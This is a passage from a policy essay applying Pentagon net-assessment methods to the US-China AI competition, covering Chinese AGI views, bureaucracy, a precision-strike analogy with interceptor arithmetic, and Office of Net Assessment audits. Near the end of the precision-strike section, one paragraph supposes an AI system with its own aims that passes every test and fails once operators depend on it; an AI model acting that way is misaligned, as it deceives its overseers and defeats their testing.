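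The documents are weaker evidence than they look, because the Chinese term for AGI can also mean general-purpose AI. The Jamestown Foundation article also cites Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, who called AGI a certainty, as a sign of what the party-state believes. But Wu runs a company that sells cloud computing, and we may learn no more about Xi Jinping's views from Wu's remark than Americans learned about the Kremlin's from the tank marshal's articles.

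More recent evidence suggests that interest in AGI is growing, at least among companies. *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026) reports that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said he was committed to AGI at a closed investor meeting in May, according to a leaked transcript. Chinese researchers are also publishing more papers on AI that could direct its own improvement. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute told Thompson that Chinese firms take AGI more seriously than most people believe, though he called himself an outlier.

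Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told Thompson that Xi sees AI mainly as something that will improve a huge number of industries. He said China's leaders now care about AI far more than any other technology, but they don't judge each new development by whether it brings AGI closer. This is compatible with Chorzempa's account, which described companies rather than political leaders.

CSET's *China's Embodied AI* (2025) describes Chinese support for robots and other AI with physical bodies as both a commercial effort and a route to AGI. Some Chinese researchers doubt that larger language models will lead to AGI and expect more from machines that learn by acting in the physical world. According to American Affairs, this idea has reached the latest five-year plan, although the view of AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity is perhaps more influential. A subsidy for a robot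 maker therefore fits both Chan's account and the opposing one. An assessor who looked only for giant data centres could miss part of a Chinese effort to build AGI.

*Superpowers and AGI* (August 2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, considers four interpretations of China's approach and concludes that the truth is probably a messy, changing mixture of them all. AGI is moving up Beijing's list of priorities, but it doesn't guide the Chinese AI community as it guides Silicon Valley, and it may never do so. This seems the best reading of the evidence in late 2026. Some leading companies want AGI, while the national leadership still mainly emphasises using AI.

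### Who decides in Beijing

In China, authority over AI is spread across many bodies. The responsibilities below come from Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI Dialogue*, a guide to the safety talks that Presidents Xi and Trump agreed to in May 2026. The right-hand column is an inference from those responsibilities.

| Body | Main responsibility | Likely first question about a new model |
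|---|---|---|
| Cyberspace Administration | Online content, algorithms, data security | Will it produce forbidden political content? |
| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Industrial policy, technical standards | Can Chinese factories use it? |
| National Development and Reform Commission | Planning, investment, computing infrastructure | Is it a good use of scarce chips and power? |
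| Ministry of Science and Technology | Research funding | Does it advance Chinese science? |
| Ministry of Foreign Affairs | International talks | How does it affect China's position abroad? |
| Ministries of Public Security and State Security | Cybercrime, network security, intelligence | Could criminals or foreign spies exploit it? |
| People's Liberation Army | Military use | Does it help in a war? |

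No single body has both the expertise to judge the risks of frontier models and the authority to act on them across the government. Xi has divided the work among senior leaders instead of putting one of them in charge. His chief of staff, Cai Qi, has a senior position in the party commission that oversees the Cyberspace Administration, so the agency's warnings probably reach the top quickly. The Foreign Ministry lacks the rank and budget to direct other ministries, so its diplomats could make a sincere promise to Washington that they could not enforce at home.

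Companies don't always follow the state's wishes either. In 2023 Beijing created a National Data Administration to build a national data market, but companies reportedly resisted its early attempts to list the data they held. The army has an easier way to get what it wants from companies. Since 2018 its rapid response groups have looked for commercial breakthroughs in cities such as Shenzhen and connected them with military users.

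The Soviet comparison is limited because Xi is a much stronger leader than Brezhnev, who was too ill to control Soviet industry as it gained power. The overlapping responsibilities may also be partly Xi's own design, since they let agencies check one another. He could quickly settle an argument among his ministries if he decided that AGI mattered enough.

### What the Americans want

A Chinese assessor would find it just as hard to treat the United States as a single actor. American labs want to build AGI, and cloud companies are investing enormous sums in the computing it may need. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* cites a projection that American spending on AI computing will pass $2.8 trillion by 2029. Investors need revenue to justify that spending, so they have reason to favour quick releases and foreign customers. Nvidia wants to sell chips in China, while Anthropic wants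 Washington to restrict those sales.

The Pentagon wants useful weapons and reliable suppliers. Many in Congress want to protect American technology, and Chan testified at a hearing titled "China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge". Yet Ferguson (2026) writes in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* that the federal government has resisted the states' attempts to regulate AI while leaving the job to Congress, and that neither the race among companies nor the one between countries is meaningfully regulated.

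The US government's treatment of Anthropic shows how inconsistently its different parts act. According to Asia Society, the Energy Department's national laboratories have tested the company's models for nuclear risks in a top-secret setting since April 2024. The Pentagon has had a running dispute with the company. In April 2026 the White House forced out the new head of the testing centre CAISI after four days because he had worked at Anthropic. An order based on Commerce Department export rules later barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 model. An analyst in Beijing who relied on any one of these episodes could draw a confident but mistaken conclusion about how the US government regards its AI companies.

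The changes in American chip policy could come from chip sellers, rival labs, security officials and trade negotiators winning at different times. Beijing may instead see a plan to keep Chinese firms dependent and then cut them off.

### Mistaking business for state strategy

An article on China-US Focus, a Hong Kong website, describes Stargate, a private venture to build data centres, as the cornerstone of the American executive order on AI infrastructure of January 2025. But President Biden signed that order a week before OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate under President Trump. The article shows how easily a foreign account can mistake a company's investment for a government plan, though it doesn't prove that Chinese officials make the same mistake.

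Asia Society describes the same problem on both sides. Beijing sees American labs' close work with their government as further evidence that the labs belong to the national security system. When Chinese researchers say they need access to a model to assess its safety, people in Washington can easily interpret this as a demand for sensitive technology.

Company forecasts can also strain relations with a rival. At a Washington event in spring 2025, Harry Krejsa of Carnegie Mellon University asked why the labs' claims hadn't done more damage to relations with China. He said that in Xi's place he would find even a tenuous American lead "nearly intolerable" (quoted in Rinehart 2025, *China's AI Strategy*). Chinese leaders may have dismissed the claims as sales talk, or they may see AI differently, as Sheehan thinks. If they dismissed the claims, their calm could end as soon as they started to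 believe them.

An assessor can also make the opposite mistake and treat state activity as ordinary business. Chinese public funds do invest in AI companies, and American security agencies do test private models. It helps to find out who paid for a project, who asked for it, and whether the company could have refused.

### Questions to ask of both sides

BDM could interview Soviet officials candidly only once the Soviet Union was collapsing. For China, an assessor has to work mostly from budgets, careers, official documents and the occasional leak. American officials and executives are easier to question, though they have their own reasons to shade the answers. The same questions apply to both countries:

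- Who prepares the options that leaders see, and which options do they leave out?
- When an official or executive makes a claim about AI, whose budget or sales does it help? Would a successor say the same?
- Which programmes would continue for five years even if the leaders lost interest?
- Which companies, ministries or local governments can refuse or delay an order?
- Do the people who understand the models have the authority to stop one, or a quick way to reach someone who does?
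- Which past success or failure do decision-makers keep citing, and how closely does it resemble the present case?
- Is a policy a choice, or the result of a shortage that might end?
- What would the government do differently if AGI became its main goal? In China, one sign would be officials taking scarce chips away from profitable services and giving them to a lab for a training run with no product in view.

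## Judging the balance once both sides have the technology: the precision-strike comparison

An assessor who knows how a rival's organisations behave can guess its next few moves. This is much harder ten or twenty years out, when the rival may have copied a new technology or found a way around it. To look that far ahead, Marshall's office studied earlier technologies that had changed warfare. It examined how long the first country had kept its lead and what happened once others caught up, then judged which of those cases the present one resembled.

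The office's best-known comparison of this kind concerned precision strike, the use of sensors and guided weapons to hit distant targets accurately. The United States led in this capability for decades, and rivals now have much of it too, so an assessor can study both the monopoly and its erosion.

### Soviet theory and American weapons

In 1978 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, started a programme called Assault Breaker. Airborne radar would find Soviet tanks far behind the front, and missiles would release small guided weapons over them. By the end of 1982 tests had shown that this could work.

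Soviet officers did most of the theorising about the precision weapons that the Americans built. They used the term *reconnaissance-strike complex* for a system that combined accurate munitions, wide-area sensors, and automated command fast enough to hit a target before it moved. *The Evolution of Precision Strike* (Watts 2013) reports that they expected weapons to reach ten times deeper than in the Second World War, and a single shot to destroy its target 60 to 90 percent of the time. The Soviets had spent heavily on tanks and aircraft since the late 1960s, and these weapons threatened to make much of that investment worthless.

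Marshall's office noticed the anxiety and concluded that the United States should increase it by investing more in such systems. In August 1991 Marshall formally asked Andrew Krepinevich, then his military assistant, to lead an assessment of whether the Soviet theorists were right. Krepinevich finished it in July 1992, and it was later published as *The Military-Technical Revolution* (Krepinevich, 2002).

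The assessment was unusual for the office because it used very little classified information and drew on many panels of experts. Marshall wanted the panels to develop a shared vocabulary, and they reached what seemed to be a consensus that a revolution had begun. That consensus is weaker evidence than it seems, because people who spend months learning to discuss a revolution in the same terms will probably agree that one is happening.

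### Four patterns from earlier revolutions

Krepinevich defined a military-technical revolution as new technology combined with new ways of fighting and new organisations, which together change the character of war. He found four patterns in the past cases:

| What happened | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides were slow to adapt | Rifled weapons and railways in the American Civil War | Neither side gained a major advantage |
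| One side adapted first | German armoured warfare, 1939 to 1942 | A decisive advantage for a few years |
| Several competitors adapted | American and Japanese aircraft carriers | Both gained greatly, and neither dominated the other |
| The payoff was obvious | Nuclear weapons | A race among those who could afford it |

He thought precision strike was about where tanks and aircraft had been in the early 1920s. The Gulf War of 1991 had shown some of its potential, as the battle of Cambrai had for tanks in 1917, and the change could take another one or two decades. The United States might extend its near-monopoly for a while, but he considered a long-term monopoly impractical because other industrial countries had the necessary technology or soon would. He recommended trying to dominate a few important areas instead.

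Krepinevich saw that a leader sometimes pays heavily for a breakthrough that others can repeat quickly and cheaply. But he expected rivals to have much more trouble combining many weapons, sensors and networks than copying any one of them. Many rivals wouldn't need to match the United States, because a country with regional ambitions only had to keep American forces out of its region, which is easier than controlling the sea and air around the world. His worst case was a "Streetfighter State" with missiles and possibly nuclear weapons, willing to accept heavy losses and to hide its forces among civilians.

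The method's weakness is that it has no rule for choosing which pattern to apply, so an assessor can get almost any forecast for the length of a lead, depending on the precedent they pick. The American monopoly on atomic bombs lasted four years. The British invented carrier aviation during the First World War and had fallen behind two rivals by the late 1930s.

### Why rivals took so long to catch up

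Other militaries had ample opportunity to see what precision weapons could do. A Pentagon advisory board estimated that a ton of guided munitions in the Gulf War typically achieved as much as 12 to 20 tons of unguided ones. Guided weapons made up less than 8 percent of the munitions used in that air campaign and more than 60 percent of those used in the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

Yet in 2013 Watts, who had served twice in Marshall's office, found that long-range precision strike was still virtually an American monopoly. Few people in the mid-1990s had expected that. He argued that other countries had less need of it because they had no worldwide commitments. He added that Britain and France could have developed it but were unwilling to pay, and that Russia lacked both the money and a pressing reason to develop it.

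Hitting fleeting targets was also very hard. In 1991 American forces had almost no success destroying Iraq's mobile Scud launchers, even when a launch had just revealed the launcher's position to nearby aircrews. The Americans got much better at it during years of hunting individual terrorist leaders, an experience that most other militaries never had.

Watts defines "long-range" by how the attacker finds the target, not by distance. Long-range strike needs a network that can locate a target and direct a weapon to it in near real time. An attack on an air base doesn't need such a network, however far the missile flies, because the base doesn't move. Precision against fixed targets is cheap and spreads fast. The US Army was developing a kit, with a target price under $3,000, that screws into the nose of an ordinary artillery shell. Half of unguided shells fired 30 kilometres land within 260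 metres of the aim point, while half of those with the kit land within 30 metres.

### When both sides have the weapons

Watts and Krepinevich both went on to the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments (CSBA), a Washington institute that Krepinevich led. There they worked out what a *mature precision-strike regime* would look like. In such a regime, both sides have accurate long-range weapons and the sensors to aim them, not only the side that developed them first.

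*The Likely Future Course of the Revolution in Military Affairs* (2010), a CSBA study for the Pentagon, listed changes that might come by 2050. American dependence on satellites and computer networks could become a serious weakness. Aircraft carriers might not survive near a hostile coast, and better radar could erode the advantage of stealth aircraft. Ports, bases and massed troops would probably become highly vulnerable. The usual American way of fighting overseas, from large bases close to the enemy, might then cost too much to continue.

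Once anything visible is at risk, hiding and dispersal become more valuable. In *Maritime Warfare in a Mature Precision-Strike Regime*, Krepinevich (2014) argues that satellites and long-range missiles could shrink the oceans to the size of the Mediterranean. Surface fleets would stay out of range most of the time and dash in briefly to attack. Each side would try to blind the other's sensors, and might pretend its own had failed in order to lure enemy ships into an ambush.

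Weapon stockpiles would also matter more. Guidance can make a missile accurate at any range, but extra range still costs money, so even the richest countries will have few weapons that can hit moving targets far away. Krepinevich suggests that armour and damage control may regain value, because a ship that takes three hits to sink uses up three scarce missiles.

Defences also reduce how many weapons reach their targets. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, Mark Gunzinger and Bryan Clark of CSBA estimated that the share of American guided weapons that get through would probably fall below 50 percent against an opponent with basic defences, while planners usually assume a share near 100 percent. At 50 percent, an attacker needs twice as many weapons to do the same damage. Maurer (2023), in *The Future of Precision-Strike Warfare*, expects long wars in which each side destroys the other's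 ability to project power and neither can win quickly.

Much of this forecasting came from a small group. Marshall had employed two of its main authors, and the Pentagon paid for some of the work, so agreement among CSBA's studies shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

### A salvo of 100 missiles

Arithmetic shows why stocks matter so much. Suppose 100 missiles are flying toward a base that has 160 interceptors, each with a 70 percent chance of a hit. The defenders fire two at each missile, so they can engage 80 missiles. Both interceptors miss 9 percent of the time (0.3 × 0.3), so about 7 of the 80 get through. The other 20 face no interceptors, so about 27 missiles reach the base.

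Adding interceptors would help more than improving them. If each interceptor's chance of a hit rose from 70 to 90 percent, about 21 missiles would still get through, nearly all of them because the defenders had run out of interceptors. Adding 40 interceptors with the original 70 percent chance would cut the number to 9.

The way the defenders fire also makes a large difference:

| Firing rule | Interceptors used | Missiles that get through |
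|---|---|---|
| Two at each missile until none are left | 160 | 27 |
| One at each missile | 100 | 30 |
| Two at each of 60 missiles, one at each of the other 40 | 160 | 17 |
| One at each missile, then two at each survivor | 160 | 3 |

The last rule is far better, but it works only if the defenders have time for a second shot and radar good enough to see which missiles survived. An attacker can prevent its use by destroying the radar first.

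If another 100 missiles arrive the next day, a base that used the first rule has no interceptors left and takes 127 hits over the two days. A base that fired single shots still has 60 interceptors, which can stop about 42 of the second salvo, so it takes 88 hits in total. A commander who expects a long war may therefore accept slightly more damage on the first day.

Dispersal can do more than either. If the defenders hide 50 aircraft at random among 200 shelters, 27 missiles that each hit a different shelter will destroy about 7 aircraft. If all 50 are parked on one open apron, a few missiles may be enough to destroy them.

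The example assumes that each interceptor succeeds or fails independently, but real failures often happen together, as when jamming or a decoy makes a whole battery miss. The example also leaves out cost. The Patriot, the main American interceptor for defending bases, costs roughly $4 million, so 160 of them cost about $640 million.

### What Ukraine and the Iran war suggest

The war in Ukraine supports parts of the forecast. It has been long, as Maurer would expect, and cheap precision weapons have played a large role. CSIS's *Last Rounds?* describes small piloted drones with a range of about 20 miles as vital to the fighting. Ukraine has also received more than 600 Patriot interceptors and wants more. But neither side could strike on the American scale, and minefields, artillery and shortages of soldiers also help explain why the front has moved slowly.

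Weapons also spread in directions that forecasters in the 1990s hardly considered. Russia copied an Iranian attack drone, the Shahed-136, for use against Ukraine. The United States had the most advanced precision weapons in the world but found that it lacked a cheap one, so it then copied the Shahed too. The American version costs about $35,000 and flies roughly 500 miles with a 40-pound warhead.

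The American war with Iran in 2026 was a harder test for forward bases. Iran hit more than 200 targets in seven countries, killing seven American service members and injuring over 400, according to Brookings' *The end of the American way of war?* (2026). It concentrated on what keeps an air force flying, such as fuel, hangars, radars and refuelling aircraft. Some of the damaged aircraft were parked in the open in predictable places. Iranian mines, missiles and drones also made the US Navy reluctant to send destroyers into the Gulf regularly.

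Dispersal worked where the Americans had prepared for it. Several missiles hit the command centre in Qatar that the United States had used to run earlier air campaigns. According to the Washington Examiner's *Will the US reevaluate its Middle East bases after the Iran war?*, commanders had expected such an attack and were directing the campaign from South Carolina.

The evidence on stocks is less clear. In April CSIS estimated that the United States might have used more than half of its pre-war supply of four of the seven most important munitions in 39 days. But it judged that enough remained for any plausible continuation of this war, and that the real danger lay in a later war against China. One reason was that Iran was firing less. Iran launched more than 2,000 drones and more than 500 ballistic missiles in the first four days, but within a week its drone launches had fallen by 83 percent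 and its missile launches by 90 percent.

Large-scale fighting resumed in July and paused again later that month. *The interceptor crisis behind the Iran war pause* (Crissy, 2026) connected the pause with shortages of interceptors. In August an official called stocks "extremely low", although analysts told ABC News that the United States could still escalate to full-scale war (*Crucial US missile stockpiles 'extremely low', official says*, 2026). By September the Congressional Budget Office estimated that the country had used between half and two-thirds of its main missile-defence interceptors since June 2025. *Iran war has cost $38 billion, depleted two-thirds of US missile interceptors* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that replacing them could take at least five years. The shortages probably made American leaders more cautious, but they hadn't made fighting impossible.

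Neither war shows a mature precision-strike regime. Most of Iran's known successes were against bases and other targets that don't move, which Watts would class as the cheap, short-range kind of precision. The United States hit more than 13,000 targets before the April ceasefire and kept operating in the region throughout. The war is good evidence that bases are no longer safe, even from a much weaker country, but we can learn little from it about whether China could find and sink a carrier a thousand miles out to sea.

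### Applying the comparison to AI

Robert Work, deputy secretary of defense from 2014 to 2017, made the connection between precision strike and AI part of Pentagon policy. The Pentagon uses "offset" to mean a technological lead that makes up for a rival's advantages, usually in numbers. Nuclear weapons were the first offset, in the 1950s, and precision strike with stealth was the second. Russia and China were catching up with the second offset, so Work promoted a third, built on AI and autonomous machines working with people. He expected this lead to be harder to keep because so much of the technology came from commercial companies.

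CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* extends the idea by dividing the future competition into four phases. In the first, both countries are pursuing AGI. In the second, one is close to it, and in the third, only one has it. In the fourth, both have it, the equivalent of a mature precision-strike regime. CNAS warns that the phases could blur if nobody can tell exactly when AGI arrives.

| | Precision strike | AI |
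|---|---|---|
| Length of the monopoly | Over 20 years for long-range strike | Months for released models, probably longer for advanced chips |
| Speed of copying | Fast for weapons, slow for networks | Fast for models, slow for computing capacity and military systems |
| Countermeasures | Hiding, decoys, jamming, attacks on satellites | Deception, corrupted data, cut communications, attacks on data centres |
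| Stocks | Missiles and interceptors, each usable once | Chips and electricity, which limit how much AI can run at a time |
| Military adoption | New weapons added to old ways of fighting | Many prototypes that troops never come to rely on |

The American monopoly in precision strike lasted partly because other countries didn't need the technology enough to pay for it. China clearly wants advanced AI and is already paying for it. AI therefore looks closer to Krepinevich's nuclear pattern, in which the weapon's value was obvious and the first rival took four years to build one. An assessor with a twenty-year horizon should probably assume that the United States and China will have similar models for most of that time.

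Similar models wouldn't make the two countries equal, because a lab that copies a model gets its abilities but not the compute to run it. This closely resembles Krepinevich's point about range and cost. If both countries had the same AGI and one had ten times as many suitable chips, it could run about ten times as many copies to do research, write software or plan operations at the same time. Chips, unlike interceptors, aren't used up, so a shortage of compute limits the pace of work more than the length of a war.

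A war could change that. A large data centre can't move, is hard to hide, and needs a lot of power and cooling. In Watts's terms, it is a target for short-range precision strike, the kind already spreading. Countries that expect to depend on AI in wartime may have to disperse and protect their computing, much as Brookings recommends for air bases.

An opponent can also make AI useless without destroying it. The Cipher Brief reported in June 2026 that most military AI works only with an internet connection, which an enemy would quickly try to cut. An Army project to build AI that works without one was still at an early stage. Aaron Estes, a former defence and intelligence official, told the publication that military AI must also cope with deception and deliberate manipulation, which tools for ordinary office work rarely face.

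The comparison with precision strike seems most useful for judging adoption. Krepinevich thought changing military organisations would be the hardest part of the revolution. Such change had usually required senior officers who believed in the new methods and could protect and promote the younger officers who took them up. Twenty years later, Watts found that the American services had mostly fitted precision weapons into existing units and plans. The Cipher Brief argues similarly that a lead of a few months in AI models matters little when armies need years to absorb them. It also reports that a Pentagon strategy of January 2026 called for speed, but the budget didn't reflect this.

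Suppliers can slow adoption too. In 1992 Krepinevich worried that a foreign country might hold a "technological veto" over American forces by refusing to supply parts. In AI the refusal came from an American company, Anthropic, which had a $200 million Pentagon contract but would not drop its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued.

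### Where the comparison fails

A thief can copy an AI model in hours, much faster than any country has acquired a missile industry. But precision strike suggests that having the model may not be enough, since guided weapons also spread quickly while the networks that made them most effective did not. To use a stolen model, a military still needs chips, secure connections, good military data and officers who know when to trust it. This argument is weaker for hacking, where a model and some computers may be most of what an attacker needs.

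Unlike guided missiles, AI may speed up its own improvement. A short lag could then mean a very large difference in capability. Suppose a follower stays six months behind. If the leader's abilities, on some measure, double every year, the leader is 1.4 times as capable as the follower. If they double every month, it is 64 times as capable. A defender of the comparison can reply that faster research doesn't remove delays elsewhere. CSIS puts the time from a budget request to the last delivery of a batch of missiles at more than four years, and an army still has to train its people. This reply is reasonable for the next few years, but it would be much weaker if AI learned to run factories and operate weapons with little human help.

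A lead might also prove decisive before anyone catches up. Germany's enemies had learned to fight armoured warfare by 1943, but France had already been defeated in 1940. But two decades of near-monopoly in precision strike didn't give the United States easy victories over insurgents in Iraq and Afghanistan. CNAS argues that a country with AGI would still have to turn it into wealth, military power or influence at a reasonable cost, and might fail.

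Nuclear weapons are a better reason for doubt. France had nothing that could deter a German breakthrough, but China has a nuclear arsenal and could threaten to use it if it feared a rival's decisive AI lead. This deterrent depends on the arsenal surviving an attack. Watts cites research by Keir Lieber and Daryl Press suggesting that better sensors and accuracy have already made strikes on nuclear forces more feasible. American aircrews failed in their hunt for mobile launchers in 1991. If AI made such launchers easy to find, a short lead could matter much more than the history of precision strike suggests.

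Finally, an AI system might have aims of its own, which a missile does not. An assessor can treat AI's ordinary mistakes like the rate at which missiles miss or explode on their launchers, and lower the estimate of what an AI-equipped force can do. That adjustment doesn't work for a system that acts against its operators, because it might perform well in every test and fail only once they depend on it.

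## Writing a diagnosis and getting it used

By this stage an assessor has a set of comparisons, a few asymmetries that look usable and some guesses about the next twenty years. Someone who can act on them has to read them. Staff at the Office of Net Assessment (ONA) listed eight types of product when the Pentagon's inspector general evaluated the office (DoD OIG, 2022). The shortest was a two-page memorandum to the secretary of defense, which might take less than a week to produce. A full assessment could take six to eight years and look thirty years ahead.

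A finished assessment should cover five things:

- The state of the competition: who is ahead, in what, and by which measure.
- The trends, and where they are likely to lead.
- The main asymmetries, and whether either side can use them.
- The uncertainties, with the evidence that would reduce them.
- The problems and opportunities that the reader could do something about.

The last item comes closest to advice. In *Net Assessment and Military Strategy*, a review of a book of essays on the method, Hoffman writes that assessments help leaders get past the uncertainty that can paralyse investment decisions, so that scarce money goes where it does the most good. Showing a secretary where money would do the most good usually implies that he should spend it there.

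### One AI finding written twice

In a 1972 memorandum, Marshall described net assessment as diagnostic and not intended to recommend force levels. He doubted that the method could give concrete advice, and he was also wary of settling on one response too early. In a draft memorandum that Andre quotes, Marshall expected great uncertainty about how the Soviets would react, and wanted the Pentagon to develop several options and choose among them as the reaction became clearer.

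Advice also starts fights over money. In 1987 Secretary of Defense Caspar Weinberger asked for lists of the ten most promising technologies and the ten most promising weapon systems, and said he would give them high priority in the budget. Officials argued over what belonged on the lists, and the planners meant to use them found them of little help. The armed services are also likely to share less data with an assessor who recommends cuts.

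The difference is easier to see with a real finding. Written as a diagnosis, the evidence on Chinese access to chips might read like this:

> American developers lead Chinese ones by roughly four to eight months in released models, and by more in computing power. Chinese labs make up part of the difference by renting chips abroad and by training on the outputs of American models. New American rules restrict this renting, so major Chinese releases may slow down in 2027. The same rules give more customers to Chinese chipmakers, who may be able to supply the labs in the 2030s. We do not know how much of China's present capability depends on foreign chips. The interval between major Chinese releases would be good evidence of this.

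Written as a prescription, it might read like this:

> The United States should enforce the new rules strictly, press its allies to adopt them, and refuse further licences for advanced chips until at least 2030.

The second version is shorter and much easier to act on. It also makes three judgments that the first does not: that slowing Chinese labs in 2027 matters more than a stronger Chinese chip industry in 2035, that Nvidia's lost sales are acceptable, and that the added risk over Taiwan is tolerable. An official could agree with the whole diagnosis and still want to sell China more chips to keep its labs dependent on American suppliers. If that official received only the prescription, he would probably reject the evidence along with the advice.

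The diagnosis isn't neutral either. Its author asked how long the American lead would last, so a reader will naturally look for ways to make it last longer. If the author had asked which developers, in either country, were most likely to release a dangerous model, he or she would have used different evidence and might hardly have mentioned chip exports. Marshall's critics are right that whoever picks the question and the rival has already influenced the policy. At ONA, the director picked the topics for in-house work, based on his meetings with the secretary or on what he thought senior leaders might want to know.

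The wording of a question can limit the answer, as a bill in Congress shows. The *China AI Power Report Act*, from Senators Husted and Warner, would require the secretaries of commerce and state to assess how well American export controls work, identify loopholes and recommend action "to strengthen export controls and enforcement". Officials who concluded that the controls were doing more harm than good would have no obvious place to say so.

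Marshall didn't always keep diagnosis separate from recommendations. Competitive strategies is a method for deciding what to do, and his office had urged more investment in precision weapons. Still, the separation seems worth keeping, because it lets readers who want different policies argue from the same evidence. An assessor can steer readers less by stating the question at the top, explaining the choice of rival, and naming at least one question the assessment leaves aside.

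### One reader and few copies

Marshall's office wrote mainly for the secretary of defense, and an act of Congress for fiscal 2015 required the director to report directly to the secretary. The office had 14 full-time staff at the time of the inspector general's evaluation. It delivered almost all its work on paper, with strict instructions not to pass it on, and the director decided who received each piece.

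This arrangement makes candour easier. An analyst who thinks the Navy is buying the wrong ships can say so more freely if the Navy won't immediately receive a copy. DoD OIG interviewed five senior officials who regularly received the office's work. All five considered the office an honest broker outside the Pentagon bureaucracy, and one valued its freedom to take intellectual risks. However, the sample is small, and regular recipients are probably well disposed towards the office.

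Those officials had trouble finding out what else the office had written. One was about to start a study of Chinese strategic plans when he discovered that ONA had already covered the subject. The inspectors recommended a searchable list of the office's work for senior leaders. James Baker, the director, refused because he already kept those leaders informed through calls, emails and meetings, and he thought no search tool would give them an accurate picture.

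The office also had no written procedure for choosing, producing or checking its in-house work. New analysts received a reading file of several hundred pages, a 90-minute introduction and a memorandum setting out their assignments. The chief of staff called net assessment more art than science. When the inspectors asked for written standards, Baker replied that more elaborate regulations don't produce good intellectual work.

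He was probably right about choosing topics and framing arguments, but not about recording sources, since noting whom an analyst interviewed doesn't limit anyone's imagination. Secrecy makes such records more important because few outsiders will be able to check the work.

### The dispute over contracts and output

An office of 14 people can't be expert in everything, so ONA bought much of its research. From fiscal 2016 to the end of 2020, the Pentagon awarded 92 contracts on its behalf, worth $35.4 million. Senator Chuck Grassley began investigating these purchases in January 2019, starting with the work of Stefan Halper, a professor who had also been an FBI informant in the investigation of Donald Trump's 2016 campaign.

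In a July 2020 Senate speech, *Office of Net Assessment*, Grassley complained that the office had never required Halper to prove he had spoken to the people he cited, including Russian intelligence officers. Baker had repeatedly told Grassley that Halper's work was of high quality. The inspector general's review of the contracts found the files were incomplete and that the problem went beyond Halper.

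A wider audit, DoD OIG's *Audit of the Office of Net Assessment’s Contract Administration Procedures* (2022), later examined 23 contracts and found problems with all of them. Staff had improperly approved $9.8 million in invoices, and the auditors warned that the office might not have received everything it paid for.

Much of the fault lay with Washington Headquarters Services, the agency that handles contracts for the secretary's staff. It was supposed to issue letters authorising ONA employees to supervise contractors, but often didn't. Baker replied that trained people had supervised the contractors with the agency's approval, and that waiting for the letters would have stopped the research programme. The $9.8 million is the value of invoices that went through an improper process. Some of that money may have bought poor research, but the audit doesn't establish how much.

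The inspector general's separate evaluation raised more doubts about what the office chose to buy. The office paid $360,603 for a study of American military strategy even though two of its analysts had rated the proposal "marginal", which should have ruled it out. It paid another $648,728 for a Hudson Institute study called "Civilization and Barbarism in Future World Politics", although one analyst had read that proposal five times without working out its purpose.

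Baker answered that 125 of the 127 proposals in the sample had followed the rules, and that a director may overrule his analysts on a subject he knows better than they do. An office that looks for unusual ideas will fund some strange ones, so a reviewer's dislike isn't decisive. But neither Baker nor his chief of staff could say why they had funded the other two.

*Grassley Digs into Waste, Fraud and Abuse at DOD's Office of Net Assessment* (Senator Chuck Grassley's office, 2025) also objected to the subjects of the research. It singled out a 2009 workshop paper that traced American belligerence partly to Scotch-Irish culture, and a study of Vladimir Putin's movements and neurological development. Grassley thought these had nothing to do with net assessment. That goes too far, because assessors are supposed to study the habits of their own side as well as the other's. It is fair to ask whether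 these papers studied those habits well. Taxpayers could not easily ask the same about the rest of the research, because in 2020 the Office of Net Assessment classified its entire list of contracts and then refused to declassify it.

His most damaging charge was that the office had stopped producing net assessments in 2007. In the July 2020 speech, he said Baker had testified under oath that there had been no *annual* net assessments since 2007. In a December letter to the inspector general, Grassley (2020) dropped the word "annual" and wrote that there had been none at all. The change matters because the office doesn't work to an annual schedule.

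The inspectors obtained lists of more than 500 products since 2007. They reviewed 29, of which four were labeled "net assessment", and the office reported issuing two net assessment products in 2020. Grassley's broader claim looks wrong, at least if one accepts the office's labels. But the inspectors never gave a total for finished assessments, and one can't be estimated from the 29 because they were chosen to cover different types and topics.

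Even the date of the last formal assessment is in dispute. The Washington Times (2016) cited a biography of Marshall as suggesting that it dated from the 1980s. A Pentagon spokesman replied that the office provided assessments "when needed or requested". People evidently meant different things by a formal assessment, and the office could have settled most of the argument by publishing a yearly count of its assessments, without their titles.

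When the Pentagon revised the office's governing directive in April 2020, it kept developing net assessments first among the director's duties. But it removed the word "shall" from the directive, which led Grassley to suspect a cover-up.

### How the Competitive Strategies Initiative lost its sponsor

The Competitive Strategies Initiative of 1986 appeared to have strong official support. Weinberger chaired its council, whose members included the service chiefs and the heads of the main defence intelligence agencies. A small office in his secretariat handled the daily work.

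The programme had weak institutional support. According to Andre, the office consisted of a colonel, three other officers and one civilian assistant, all in temporary posts, working in a former conference room on the Pentagon's ground floor. Some of the services saw no need for the programme. When the secretary's staff asked one service what it was doing to support competitive strategies, a senior official replied that its current budget plan was a competitive strategy.

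Weinberger left, and so did Graham Allison, the adviser who had persuaded him to start the Initiative. Frank Carlucci, the next secretary, kept the Initiative going at first. The council met for the sixth and last time on 15 September 1988, and its steering group stopped meeting that November. Under President George H. W. Bush the office moved to a position five levels below the secretary. Its officers rotated to other jobs, and for most of 1990 it had a staff of one.

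Andre puts more weight on incentives than on the easing of the Cold War. Too many officials thought the Initiative might upset their budgets, and too few saw what they would gain from it. That easing would have hurt any programme aimed at the Soviet Union, but it can't be the main explanation, because the meetings stopped a year before the Berlin Wall fell. Bush had also supported the idea during his campaign. The council never advised a decision directly about the long-term competition with the Soviets, and neither secretary made one, so when the sponsor left, nobody could point to a result worth defending.

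Andre concluded that direct access to the secretary didn't guarantee success, but that an office without it had virtually no chance. He compared the work to diamond mining, where a miner may dig for a long time before finding anything valuable. He also wanted an occasional early decision, so that people could see the process producing results. Marshall's office, which had permanent staff and its own reader, survived the same change of administration intact.

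### Bodies for assessing the AI competition

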